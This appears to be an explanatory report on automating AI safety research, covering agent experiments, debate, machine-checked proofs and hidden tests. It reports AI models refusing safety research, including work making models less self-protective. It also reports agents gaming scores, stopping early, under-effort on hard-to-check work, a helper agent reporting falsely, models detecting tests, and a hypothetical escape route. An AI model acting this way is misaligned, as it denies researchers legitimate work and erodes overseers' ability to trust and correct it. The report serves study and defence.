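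The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. The agent had also picked its main examples by hand with little justification. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind could work. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow and didn't think the paper they reviewed had answered its question.

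Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave up on them too soon. The first agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. The second rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that they didn't work. Because the agents had started with their most ambitious ideas, giving up early left them with the least interesting ones.

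An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts repeatedly, never recommended acceptance, and found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of designing a better study. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

These failures seem to have more than one cause. Stopping early with money left over resembles behaviour that Greenblatt observed in earlier Claude models. Better elicitation might reduce it, although explicit instructions to explore for longer did not. The agents may also have been unable to find a new approach after their first ones failed. The AI reviewer's criticisms don't establish the causes, because it rejected every draft it saw and nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good paper.

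The agents were more honest than Greenblatt's observations might suggest. Kirgis and colleagues read the records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. In five cases, a helper agent reported something false, but the main agent, which had been told to check the helpers' work, caught it each time.

To see whether the model or the software had caused the problem, Kirgis and colleagues reran the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding program. This agent found more realistic data, but it made no original contribution either. It used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly.

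Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors also had months to work and far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have published the reviews and other records so that outsiders can check their interpretation. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which might do better. But the faults the reviewers described were serious enough that bias alone is unlikely to explain both rejections.

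### Refusals and human help

An agent can also refuse to do safety research. The UK AI Security Institute placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research that the models called inappropriate or concerning.

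The models usually refused because of the purpose of the research. They often refused to help make other models less autonomous, or to contribute directly to their own training or deployment. The researchers had chosen some of the topics because earlier tests suggested that they would provoke unusual behaviour, so the models would probably refuse less often in ordinary safety work. But these topics included making models less inclined to protect themselves from being changed, which a safety team might need done, and a model that refuses this work may still be able to do it.

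Even when agents take on a task and succeed, they often need help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers its own researchers' use of agents, reports that in the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks covered all kinds of AI research, and presumably only a small part was safety research. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Those probably include much of the work that is hardest to check, where agents may need even more help.

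### What separates the successes from the failures

The model cannot explain the difference between Chen and colleagues' results and Kirgis and colleagues', because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments. One important difference between the studies is how quickly the agents learned whether an idea had worked. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a method took about half an hour to train and then received a score, so an agent with poor judgement could still do well by trying many methods and building on the best. In Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended study, the agents had no scores to help them decide which ideas deserved more work, and their poor judgement led them to drop good ones.

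People had also done much of the difficult thinking before the scored experiments began. They had decided which failures mattered, found several independent ways to measure each one, checked sample questions by hand and kept some tests secret. The agents in the open-ended study had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and reviewers found their worst mistakes there. Wen and colleagues expect the main limit on alignment research to shift from thinking of ideas to designing good tests.

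The two studies also set different standards. A conference paper has to contribute something new, while a training method can score well without being original. Of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% were versions of one approach that builds on published work. Chen and colleagues' agents also began each attempt in a fresh session with notes on what they had tried, which may have made it easier for them to abandon a bad idea than for an agent several days into a single project. Nobody has yet tested how much each of these differences matters.

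A high score alone did not show that a method worked. Agents that optimised one jailbreak benchmark scored well with methods that hardly worked elsewhere, and Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The successes that held up came from experiments with several measures, tests that the agents couldn't see, and people checking for cheating.

Many safety problems don't allow so many quick tests against a benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. They also expect some failures to appear only when an AI has been working for days. Each of the best scores in their study came after an agent had tried roughly 150 methods. If each test took two days instead of half an hour, an agent could try only about 15 in a month.

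## Why is an AI's own plan for making AI safe hard to rely on?

If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will need help to tell whether those systems are safe. Some researchers therefore want AI to do much of the work of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever in 2023 to take this approach. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team hoped to finish within four years.

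Leike told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because he thinks evaluating an answer is easier than producing one in many tasks, including alignment research. If he is right, people can supervise research they could not have done themselves.

Carlsmith makes a fuller case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compares two ways of reaching a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. People could try to build one by themselves, or they could first build an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then work on superintelligence with its help. He calls this AI an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product". An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, so if people could succeed alone, they could also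 succeed this way, and probably faster. They might also succeed this way where they would have failed alone.

Speed matters because AI can also help develop more capable AI. If that work accelerates while safety research still depends on a few human experts, the experts may run out of time. Carlsmith says people could evaluate the AI's safety work as it appears and step in when they see a problem. He also expects that somebody will probably have an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best experts before any AI can escape human control. Getting it to do that research would then be a problem of elicitation.

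### The argument against trusting the answer

A model that is capable of good safety research may still give people a bad safety plan. The argument for this has four parts:

1. What a model outputs when asked may not be the best answer it could find.
2. Training favours work that reviewers approve of, which may not be correct.
3. Reviewers often cannot tell a sound safety proposal from a plausible one.
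4. A mistake may show only after people have deployed the system, when it may be too late to correct.

None of this requires the AI to be hostile. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the most detailed version of the argument. They worry that researchers could believe they had made the next AI safe when they had not. They deliberately leave out AIs that scheme, meaning AIs that covertly pursue a hidden objective, and cases where researchers fail to find a solution and know it.

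They imagine a series of increasingly capable agents. Agent N works with human researchers on an overall safety assessment that estimates how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. In the early stages, people choose the research questions and decide what to conclude from the evidence, while agents write code and run experiments. Later, the agents propose new lines of research, invent the measures of success and write more of the assessments themselves. By then, the people are more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

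### Whether models already do their best

Greenblatt reports, in his essay for Redwood Research, that many people, especially at AI companies, believe current models sincerely try to do what they are asked. Some evidence supports this belief. The best models in Gray Swan's scenarios rarely cheated, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to work on open-ended research did not misrepresent their results. Leike says in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, such as o1 and Claude 3.7, often deceived people or cheated on tests. But he also told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that this does not mean the problem has been solved.

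An AI's good behaviour on ordinary tasks is only weak evidence that its safety proposals are reliable. Greenblatt found that models made the least effort on conceptual work that was very hard to check, and much of the research on controlling a superintelligence is of this kind. His evidence is one person's experience with older models, so it is plausible but not established that today's best models hold back on such work.

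Even a model that tries hard may not give its best answer, as the car wash question showed. Asking it many times helps only if someone can recognise a sound safety plan among the answers.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, suggests in a reply to Greenblatt that innocent mistakes may be the more serious danger. People can notice on fairly easy tasks when an AI cares more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding, so developers might fix that problem and be left with AIs that behave well but still cannot reliably solve hard alignment problems. Such an AI could produce flawed solutions that look good both to people and to itself, and its good behaviour elsewhere would make people more likely to accept them.

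### What training rewards

When researchers can score a model's work only by asking people whether they approve of it, training teaches the model to win approval. On many tasks this does little harm, because people can tell whether the work is good. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks on which human judgement is wrong in a consistent way. More feedback does not help with these tasks, because it contains the same mistakes.

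AI companies have good commercial reasons to fix sloppy or misleading work, because customers notice it and it gets in the way of the companies' own research. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, since work is hard to evaluate in many valuable fields and companies will put a lot of effort into evaluating it better. But he points out that mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and that the improvements may come too late if companies automate AI development well before the rest of science.

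Greenblatt doubts that commercial pressure will be enough, because improvements on work that is fairly easy to check may not carry over to work that is harder to check. Few customers will pay for answers to confusing questions about how to control a superhuman AI, so companies have less reason to improve their models' work on such questions.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation is clearly true of many problems. A student can follow a proof that took a mathematician years to find, and anyone can check that a key opens a lock. It is much harder to check that nobody could ever pick the lock. Checking that an AI is safe is more like checking that the lock can't be picked, because a claim of safety covers everything the AI might do, including in situations nobody has thought of.

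John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares people who ask AI to solve alignment to the client in the comic video "The Expert". The client wants seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks the client's ignorance is the main obstacle to getting useful help from an expert, and that making the expert better does little to remove it. People who know too little about a field cannot tell its real experts from confident frauds, and for the same reason they cannot tell which of an AI's answers to reward.

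In one of Wentworth's examples, a model has proposed a plan, and someone asks it whether people will be happy with the results. A colleague examines the model's internal activity while it answers and finds that it is only working out what text usually follows such a question. Their manager is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer. But the text that usually follows a question may not be true. The example fits a model that has only had pre-training better than it fits a current chatbot, and Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, but it still shows that a model's answer can be wrong even when the model isn't deceiving anyone.

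Wentworth considers whether better software could protect users from such mistakes. In his example, an aeroplane's flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. But whoever designs such a safeguard must know which mistakes users will make, so somebody still needs to be an expert. He therefore advises people who hope to hand alignment research to AI to learn more about it themselves. Even partial knowledge should help them notice more errors.

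A reader's reply defends the principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. If the principle were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment could convince others no better than someone with a wrong solution, and the reader doubts that this is the case. The reader adds that an AI could learn to explain its answers in the way that best helps its audience understand them, but sees two difficulties. Nobody could test whether the skill carried over from training to alignment research, and a reckless company might ask its own AI for advice and then follow an overconfident plan. The reader thinks AI could still give useful help with enough caution, small steps and strong safeguards, some of which do not yet exist.

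This reply shows that reviewing has some value, but that isn't enough to justify relying on a proposal. If sound proposals are rare, even fairly accurate reviewers may accept more unsound ones than sound ones.

### Three kinds of research

How well people can check research depends on its type. Carlsmith distinguishes three:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | By whether a precise measurement improved | Much of the work on making AI more capable |
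| "Normal science" | By whether the results fit the hypothesis, the predictions are new and testable, and the mathematics is right | Physics, biology, mathematics and a lot of alignment research |
| Conceptual research | Mainly by thinking about it | Philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some alignment research |

People have a good record of judging normal science, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about having AI do alignment research of that kind. They have a much weaker record of agreeing in philosophy, so he expects conceptual alignment research to be harder to hand over. He proposes starting with the research that people can judge. Many AIs could then run experiments on ways of evaluating the rest, such as methods for detecting when an AI is misleading its supervisors.

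The experiments on automated safety research partly support his classification. Agents did best when they had a number to improve. They did badly on open-ended empirical questions, but the human reviewers had little difficulty explaining what was wrong with their papers. When reviewers reject poor work, the work has wasted money but hasn't made anyone falsely confident.

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the conceptual part will come only at the end. Researchers cannot directly measure whether a very capable AI is safe, because that would mean putting it in a position to do serious harm and seeing whether it did. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and studies of a model's internal activity. Somebody must then decide how much they can infer from each result about the AI that the company wants to deploy, and even an experiment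 that is excellent normal science may not settle that question.

Work that looks mechanical also involves smaller judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret what the model does. If it chooses badly, readers of the final report may not realise that the search missed something important. Carlsmith's plan depends on how often people can catch such mistakes in empirical work, and nobody has measured this for research on the scale he has in mind.

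### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Human researchers make mistakes too, and AI safety already depends on their judgement. Research done by AI should therefore be compared with human research, not with perfection. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but give five reasons why people may find errors in AI's research harder to spot.

The first reason given is that pressure to win approval tends to leave in place the errors that judges miss. Human scientists also want reviewers to like their papers, but training adjusts a model directly towards whatever its judges approve of.

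AIs doing safety research may also make mistakes that a person would not, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might write a test for whether a model is secretly scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the name, it may detect that it is being tested. Reviewers can learn to look for revealing file names, but models can also identify who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they may detect a test from clues that no reviewer would check.

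The amount of research is another problem, because agents can produce papers much faster than people can read them. That means more errors in total and less time to find each one. A large collection of papers may also contain complicated connections that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues worry in particular about agents that design their own measures of safety. If one of these measures has a hidden flaw, all later research aimed at improving the score will inherit it.

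The other two reasons are that research done by AIs may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all, and that different AIs are more likely than different human researchers to make the same errors. An argument about superintelligence might use concepts that have no human equivalent, or rules of thumb that a model learned from more data than a person could read. People would then have to accept or reject the conclusion without understanding the reasoning.

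Bowkis and colleagues support some of these points with examples, but they have not measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. They propose an exercise in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to catch them. This would show which kinds of error reviewers miss and how well different review methods work. AI research could also be easier to check in some ways, because agents can keep complete records of their work and other agents can easily repeat an experiment, while human scientists rarely do either.

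Readers who know that AI research contains hidden errors could also trust it less. They might then treat a million AI papers as no more convincing than a few thousand human ones, and the errors would mainly waste effort. This would prevent much of the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear, if readers discounted the papers by about the right amount. To do that, they would need some idea of how common the errors were and how often several papers shared the same one.

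### How ten good results can mislead

Shared errors matter because people combine many pieces of evidence into one judgement. Suppose researchers think a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and they run ten tests on it. A safe system passes each test with a probability of 0.9, and an unsafe one with a probability of 0.3. The system passes all ten tests.

If the tests are independent, each pass is three times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, so ten passes are 3^10, or 59,049, times as likely. The remaining risk is then about 1 in 59,000, and most people would readily deploy a system with a risk that low.

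Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw, and that with this flaw an unsafe system passes them as often as a safe one. The probability that an unsafe system passes all ten is then:

0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.0349

A safe system passes all ten with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.349. Since the two kinds of system were equally likely to begin with, the risk that the system is unsafe is:

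0.0349 / (0.0349 + 0.349) ≈ 9.1%

This is more than 5,000 times the earlier figure, although every test result is the same. Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps:

| Tests passed, with no failures | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 59,000 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 9.1% |

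After the first few passes, almost all the remaining risk is that the system is unsafe and the tests share a flaw that lets it pass. More tests of the same kind can't reduce that risk, so the total never falls below 1 in 11. An eleventh test that did not share the flaw would reduce it to about 3%. If the chance of a shared flaw were 1% instead of 10%, ten passes would leave a risk of about 1%.

The numbers are invented, and a real flaw might make an unsafe system only somewhat more likely to pass. But the example shows how an assessment can be badly wrong even when none of its results is false. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ten papers suggest that the next agent is safe but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be worthless.

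Shared errors can come from three sources. Agents that are copies of one model have the same parameters and training, so a thousand of them are much less informative than a thousand independent researchers. Human reviewers share biases with one another. The research may also use the same methods and assumptions throughout, as human research often does.

Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique for studying a model's internal activity. Others are visible only when researchers compare three or more papers at once. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but any two determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If an AI became able to influence how training changes it, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

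Basing the assessment on a few important papers instead of thousands can reduce the problem. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These methods can help with connections that people know about, but the 10% in the example stands for a flaw that nobody has identified.

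### Mistakes that show too late

Science has often recovered from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and they gave up the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well where they are harder to test, as in psychology.

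Alignment research is also difficult because the most informative test may be dangerous. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that the field may lack tasks where researchers can safely learn from the outcome. Engineers who are wrong about how fast a new chip will run can measure it and try again, but a company that is wrong about whether a very powerful AI will try to seize control may not get another chance. Wentworth adds that researchers cannot fix problems by trial and error if nobody notices them.

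Moving in small steps should reduce this danger. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the methods that worked for one will probably work for the next, and an early mistake may cause a minor accident that people can learn from. This is a strong argument for automation while AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often write down their intentions or act in obviously deceptive ways.

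Small steps give less protection once an AI can do serious harm, or can behave well until it has the opportunity to do harm. There are also many steps, each depending on the last. If each of ten steps had an independent 2% chance of resting on an undetected error, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. Not every such error would cause a disaster, and later agents might find some of them. But an agent that was unsafe, or poor at judging evidence, would be helping to decide whether its successor was safe.

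People may also take longer to notice mistakes as AI improves. Abram Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, describes a developer who was thrilled with an AI tool that built whole applications from a prompt. The developer's enthusiasm faded over a few hours, apparently because the tool worked well mainly on the simple examples that people try first. Demski expects better tools to impress people for days, then for months, without necessarily solving the underlying problem. If a flawed safety method seemed to work for a year, it might shape several generations of AI before anyone found the flaw.

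Demski also tried using AI for his own mathematical research. The proofs looked plausible, but on close inspection one step would assume what he wanted to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and o1's flaws took him longer to find. Both models are now old, and mathematicians can catch such errors by asking for a proof in a form that a computer can check, but nobody can yet do the same for a claim that a superintelligence will be safe.

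### Safety research may fall behind

Even if AI helps with safety research, it may help more with making AI capable. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought that apparent-success-seeking was probably slowing safety work only modestly more than capabilities work. He expected the difference to grow as companies fixed the failures that mattered most to their customers, because more of safety research is hard to check. He thought a separate failure, models' lack of effort on very hard-to-check tasks, clearly harmed safety work more than capabilities work. Poor performance also increases risk because a company whose model does worse work than it could needs a more capable model to get the same amount of useful safety research, and a more capable model is more dangerous if it is misaligned.

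Demski argues that an AI could be good at improving AI but bad at making it safe. A reader of Demski's essay objects that an AI that produces superficially attractive nonsense simply does not work very well, so its ideas for improving AI should fail just as its safety ideas do. Demski replies that researchers can quickly test whether an idea improves an AI now, but not what its long-term effects will be. They can throw away the ideas that fail the quick tests, but some of those that pass will cause trouble later. Models can also learn from these tests, so they should get better at predicting immediate effects than distant ones.

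The reader also thinks it hardly matters whether an AI gives a convincing wrong answer or admits that it has none, since companies will build superintelligence anyway. Demski thinks it matters a great deal, but concedes that this depends on whether companies would listen. An AI that said "I don't know how to make this safe" would help only if the company was willing to stop.

Greenblatt calls the outcome he considers most likely "Slopolis", in which highly capable AIs do poor work that looks good on tasks that are hard to check, and may not know that it is poor. He thinks people could notice this problem at the time, but AI companies would have reasons not to, and it might be hard to solve. He is especially worried because he expects companies to hand almost all safety research to AI soon after AI becomes able to do it. He thinks making a vastly superhuman AI even moderately safe will take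 much new research that people cannot effectively judge.

Carlsmith is more hopeful and thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely. But he says people would have to find adequate ways to evaluate the work, deal with AIs that might scheme, and allow enough time and money for the research, and he thinks they could plausibly fail at any of these. The research would still take time even if an AI could do it, and a company racing its competitors might deploy the next system before anybody had properly checked the plan for making it safe.

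## What checks would justify relying on an AI's proposals?

People can use a proposal from an AI they don't trust if they have an independent way to check it. The checks range from computer verification of proofs, which works even if the AI is trying to mislead people, to training methods whose success people largely have to assume. The checks that require the least trust cover the narrowest claims.

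### Machine-checked proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, no matter who wrote the proof or why.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that results without one might contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

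OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

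Human review of so much material is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field and found that seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of the manuscripts were so badly written that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called them AI garbage. Mathematicians can accept a machine-checked result even if they can't follow its explanation. A whole release can be formally proved, at least on a small scale. OpenAI's model had produced a formal proof for every result in the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published two months earlier.

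Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, if the numbers in a Lean statement are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 equals 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement that uses them can look right but mean something else, so a person has to read it and all its definitions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

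The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one, and anyone who wants to rely on the other has to check it separately.

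A correct theorem about safety may rest on assumptions that don't fit the world. Suppose an AI proves that a company's software will block every attempt by a model to copy itself over the network. If the model can persuade an employee to carry its files out on a memory stick, the theorem is still true, but the model can escape. Machine-checked proof is useful for well-defined parts of a safety plan, such as the program that controls access to a network. It can't yet cover a whole plan, because nobody has defined mathematically what it means for an AI to do what people want.

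### Hidden tests and independent replication

No proof can show that a training method will make models more honest in practice, so researchers have to run experiments. They don't need to trust the AI that proposed the method if they control the tests, the scoring and the computers. The tests have to be on a machine that the AI can't reach, and the AI should get few chances to submit an answer, because Wen and colleagues' agents extracted correct answers by submitting many slightly different predictions. A final test that the AI takes only once is better still, and Chen and colleagues' secret benchmarks are a good example.

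Experiments are much less useful for ruling out rare failures. If a system fails in a fraction r of cases, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − r)^n, which is about 5% when r is 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails less than about 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases, they would need about 3 million runs without a failure. The runs would also have to resemble the situations the system will meet in use.

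Replication guards against other mistakes. Rerunning the original code can reveal made-up numbers and lucky results, but it will repeat any bug in the code. A team that writes its own code from a description of the method can catch such bugs. Testing the method on other models and with other measures of success shows whether the result holds beyond the original experiment.

A second AI can do much of this work, but if it is a copy of the first, it may make the same mistakes. Results that depend on the same earlier result can also fail together, as OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts did. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said he wasn't surprised that an error had spread from one manuscript to others. A team that replicates AI research therefore needs to check the results it builds on as well as its latest experiment.

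### Questions whose answers only the examiners know

Before asking an AI a question nobody can answer, people can test it on similar questions whose answers they know. The model must not have seen those answers, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after its training data ended. They also suggest giving an agent the records of a finished project, such as meeting notes, early drafts and code, and comparing the work it does next with what the human researchers did.

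To build such a test, the examiners would collect everything the researchers knew at a chosen point in the project and remove any hint of what they found later. They would need to include projects in which a promising idea failed, because otherwise an AI that called every idea a success would score highly. They should also decide how to mark the answers before seeing any, and mix AI answers with human ones so that the markers, unlike Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers, don't know which are which.

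In early 2026, eleven mathematicians made a test for AI from ten unpublished problems in their own research, according to *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. The company says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review, even though the mathematicians had already solved the problems. A model's proof may differ from the mathematician's, so somebody still has to check it.

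Leaked answers can make a test worthless. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only found existing solutions. This was useful, but it showed skill at searching the literature rather than solving the problems.

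Even a partial leak can badly distort a score. Suppose that a model can solve 40% of the questions unaided, and that it has seen the answers to a quarter of them. If it gets all of those right, its score will be:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55%

Examiners can look for leaked answers by comparing a model's results on problems solved before its training data ended with its results on problems solved afterwards. A sharp drop on the later ones would suggest that the model had memorised some of the earlier answers, though the later problems might just be harder. A model with web access may also find answers that somebody has discussed online. Once a question has leaked, the examiners have to replace it.

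Replacing questions is difficult because suitable research projects are scarce, and a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. A model that gets 18 of 20 questions right scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some of these experiments on older models, because more projects have been finished since those models' training data ended. The results then have to carry over to newer models.

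A company's published successes can't replace a test with known answers. OpenAI, for example, chose which mathematics results to release, and Sutherland has asked it to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Even a perfect score on a fair test would show only that the model does well on questions people have already answered. It might do worse on the harder question of how to control an AI much more capable than people are.

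### Debate and other kinds of scalable oversight

In debate, one method of scalable oversight, two AIs argue about a claim until they reach a point simple enough for a person to decide. Suppose an AI claims that a new monitoring program will catch models that hide flaws in the code they write. A debate might go as follows:

1. The first AI supports its claim with three statements. The monitor caught 95% of the flaws that researchers had planted in test programs. Those flaws resemble the ones a model would write. The monitor had not seen the test programs during its own training.
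2. A second AI disputes the statement that the monitor had not seen the test programs.
3. The first AI replies that the researchers used one list of programs for training and another for testing, and that no program is on both lists.
4. The second AI names a program that it claims is on both lists.
5. A human judge looks for the program on the two lists. If it is on both, the second AI wins.

Training rewards whichever AI wins, so the first AI has a reason to avoid claims its opponent can refute. The judge also has much less to check. If each statement rested on three more specific ones, an argument with four such levels would rest on 81 (3^4) basic facts, but the judge would have to check only the one in dispute.

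Debate works only if the second AI finds the flaw and the judge can recognise it. If both AIs have the same blind spot, neither will mention the flaw. A persuasive AI might also win with a bad argument, just as Greenblatt's AI reviewers sometimes accepted a convincing account of failed work.

Some disputes can't be settled by looking up a fact. If the second AI had disputed whether the planted flaws resembled those a model would write, experts might have disagreed about the answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods rely on the assumption that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each part of a question. Breaking up the question can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the researchers say nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

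Debate also has no good way to combine uncertain evidence. In a logical argument, the conclusion follows if all the parts are true. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and the safeguards it covers may fail together. Suppose one debate correctly establishes that a monitor misses 10% of sabotage attempts, and another that a later audit also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, about 1% of attempts will get past both. If the audit misses exactly the attempts that the monitor misses, 10% will. If they never miss the same attempt, none will. Even though both debates reached the right answer, somebody still has to find out how often the two safeguards fail together.

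Bowkis and colleagues say that considerable effort has produced minimal progress on training AI to do hard-to-check work dependably. They suggest testing debate on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Non-experts would judge answers with and without the help of a debate, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'. More accurate verdicts with debate would be evidence in its favour, though only on questions that experts can already answer. Another test, of whether AI can correctly predict events that depend on one another, would show whether it can combine related evidence.

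They also propose condensing a large collection of AI research. One agent would design a few new studies that capture the collection's findings, and a separate agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from those studies alone. If its predictions were accurate, people could concentrate on checking the new studies. People would have less to read, but if the original research was mistaken, the new studies could accurately reproduce its mistakes.

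### Training on checkable tasks and hoping the skill carries over

Developers could also train an AI on tasks they can score and hope that it becomes good at related tasks they can't score. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might learn to design new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. To predict well, it might have to learn a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model may only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

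Some people expect reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to improve everything else as well, including work that people misjudge. Models' fluent writing is poor evidence for this. No program can measure exactly what makes writing good, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers have been able to train models on it more directly.

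Better evidence would come from training several copies of a model on different checkable tasks, then giving them all research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. If the copies that learned one of the training tasks best also did best on the research problems, that task would be a promising choice. The researchers would also need to train a copy for just as long on something unrelated, to rule out a general benefit from extra training. They could repeat the experiment with problems less and less like the training tasks, to see how far the skill carries over.

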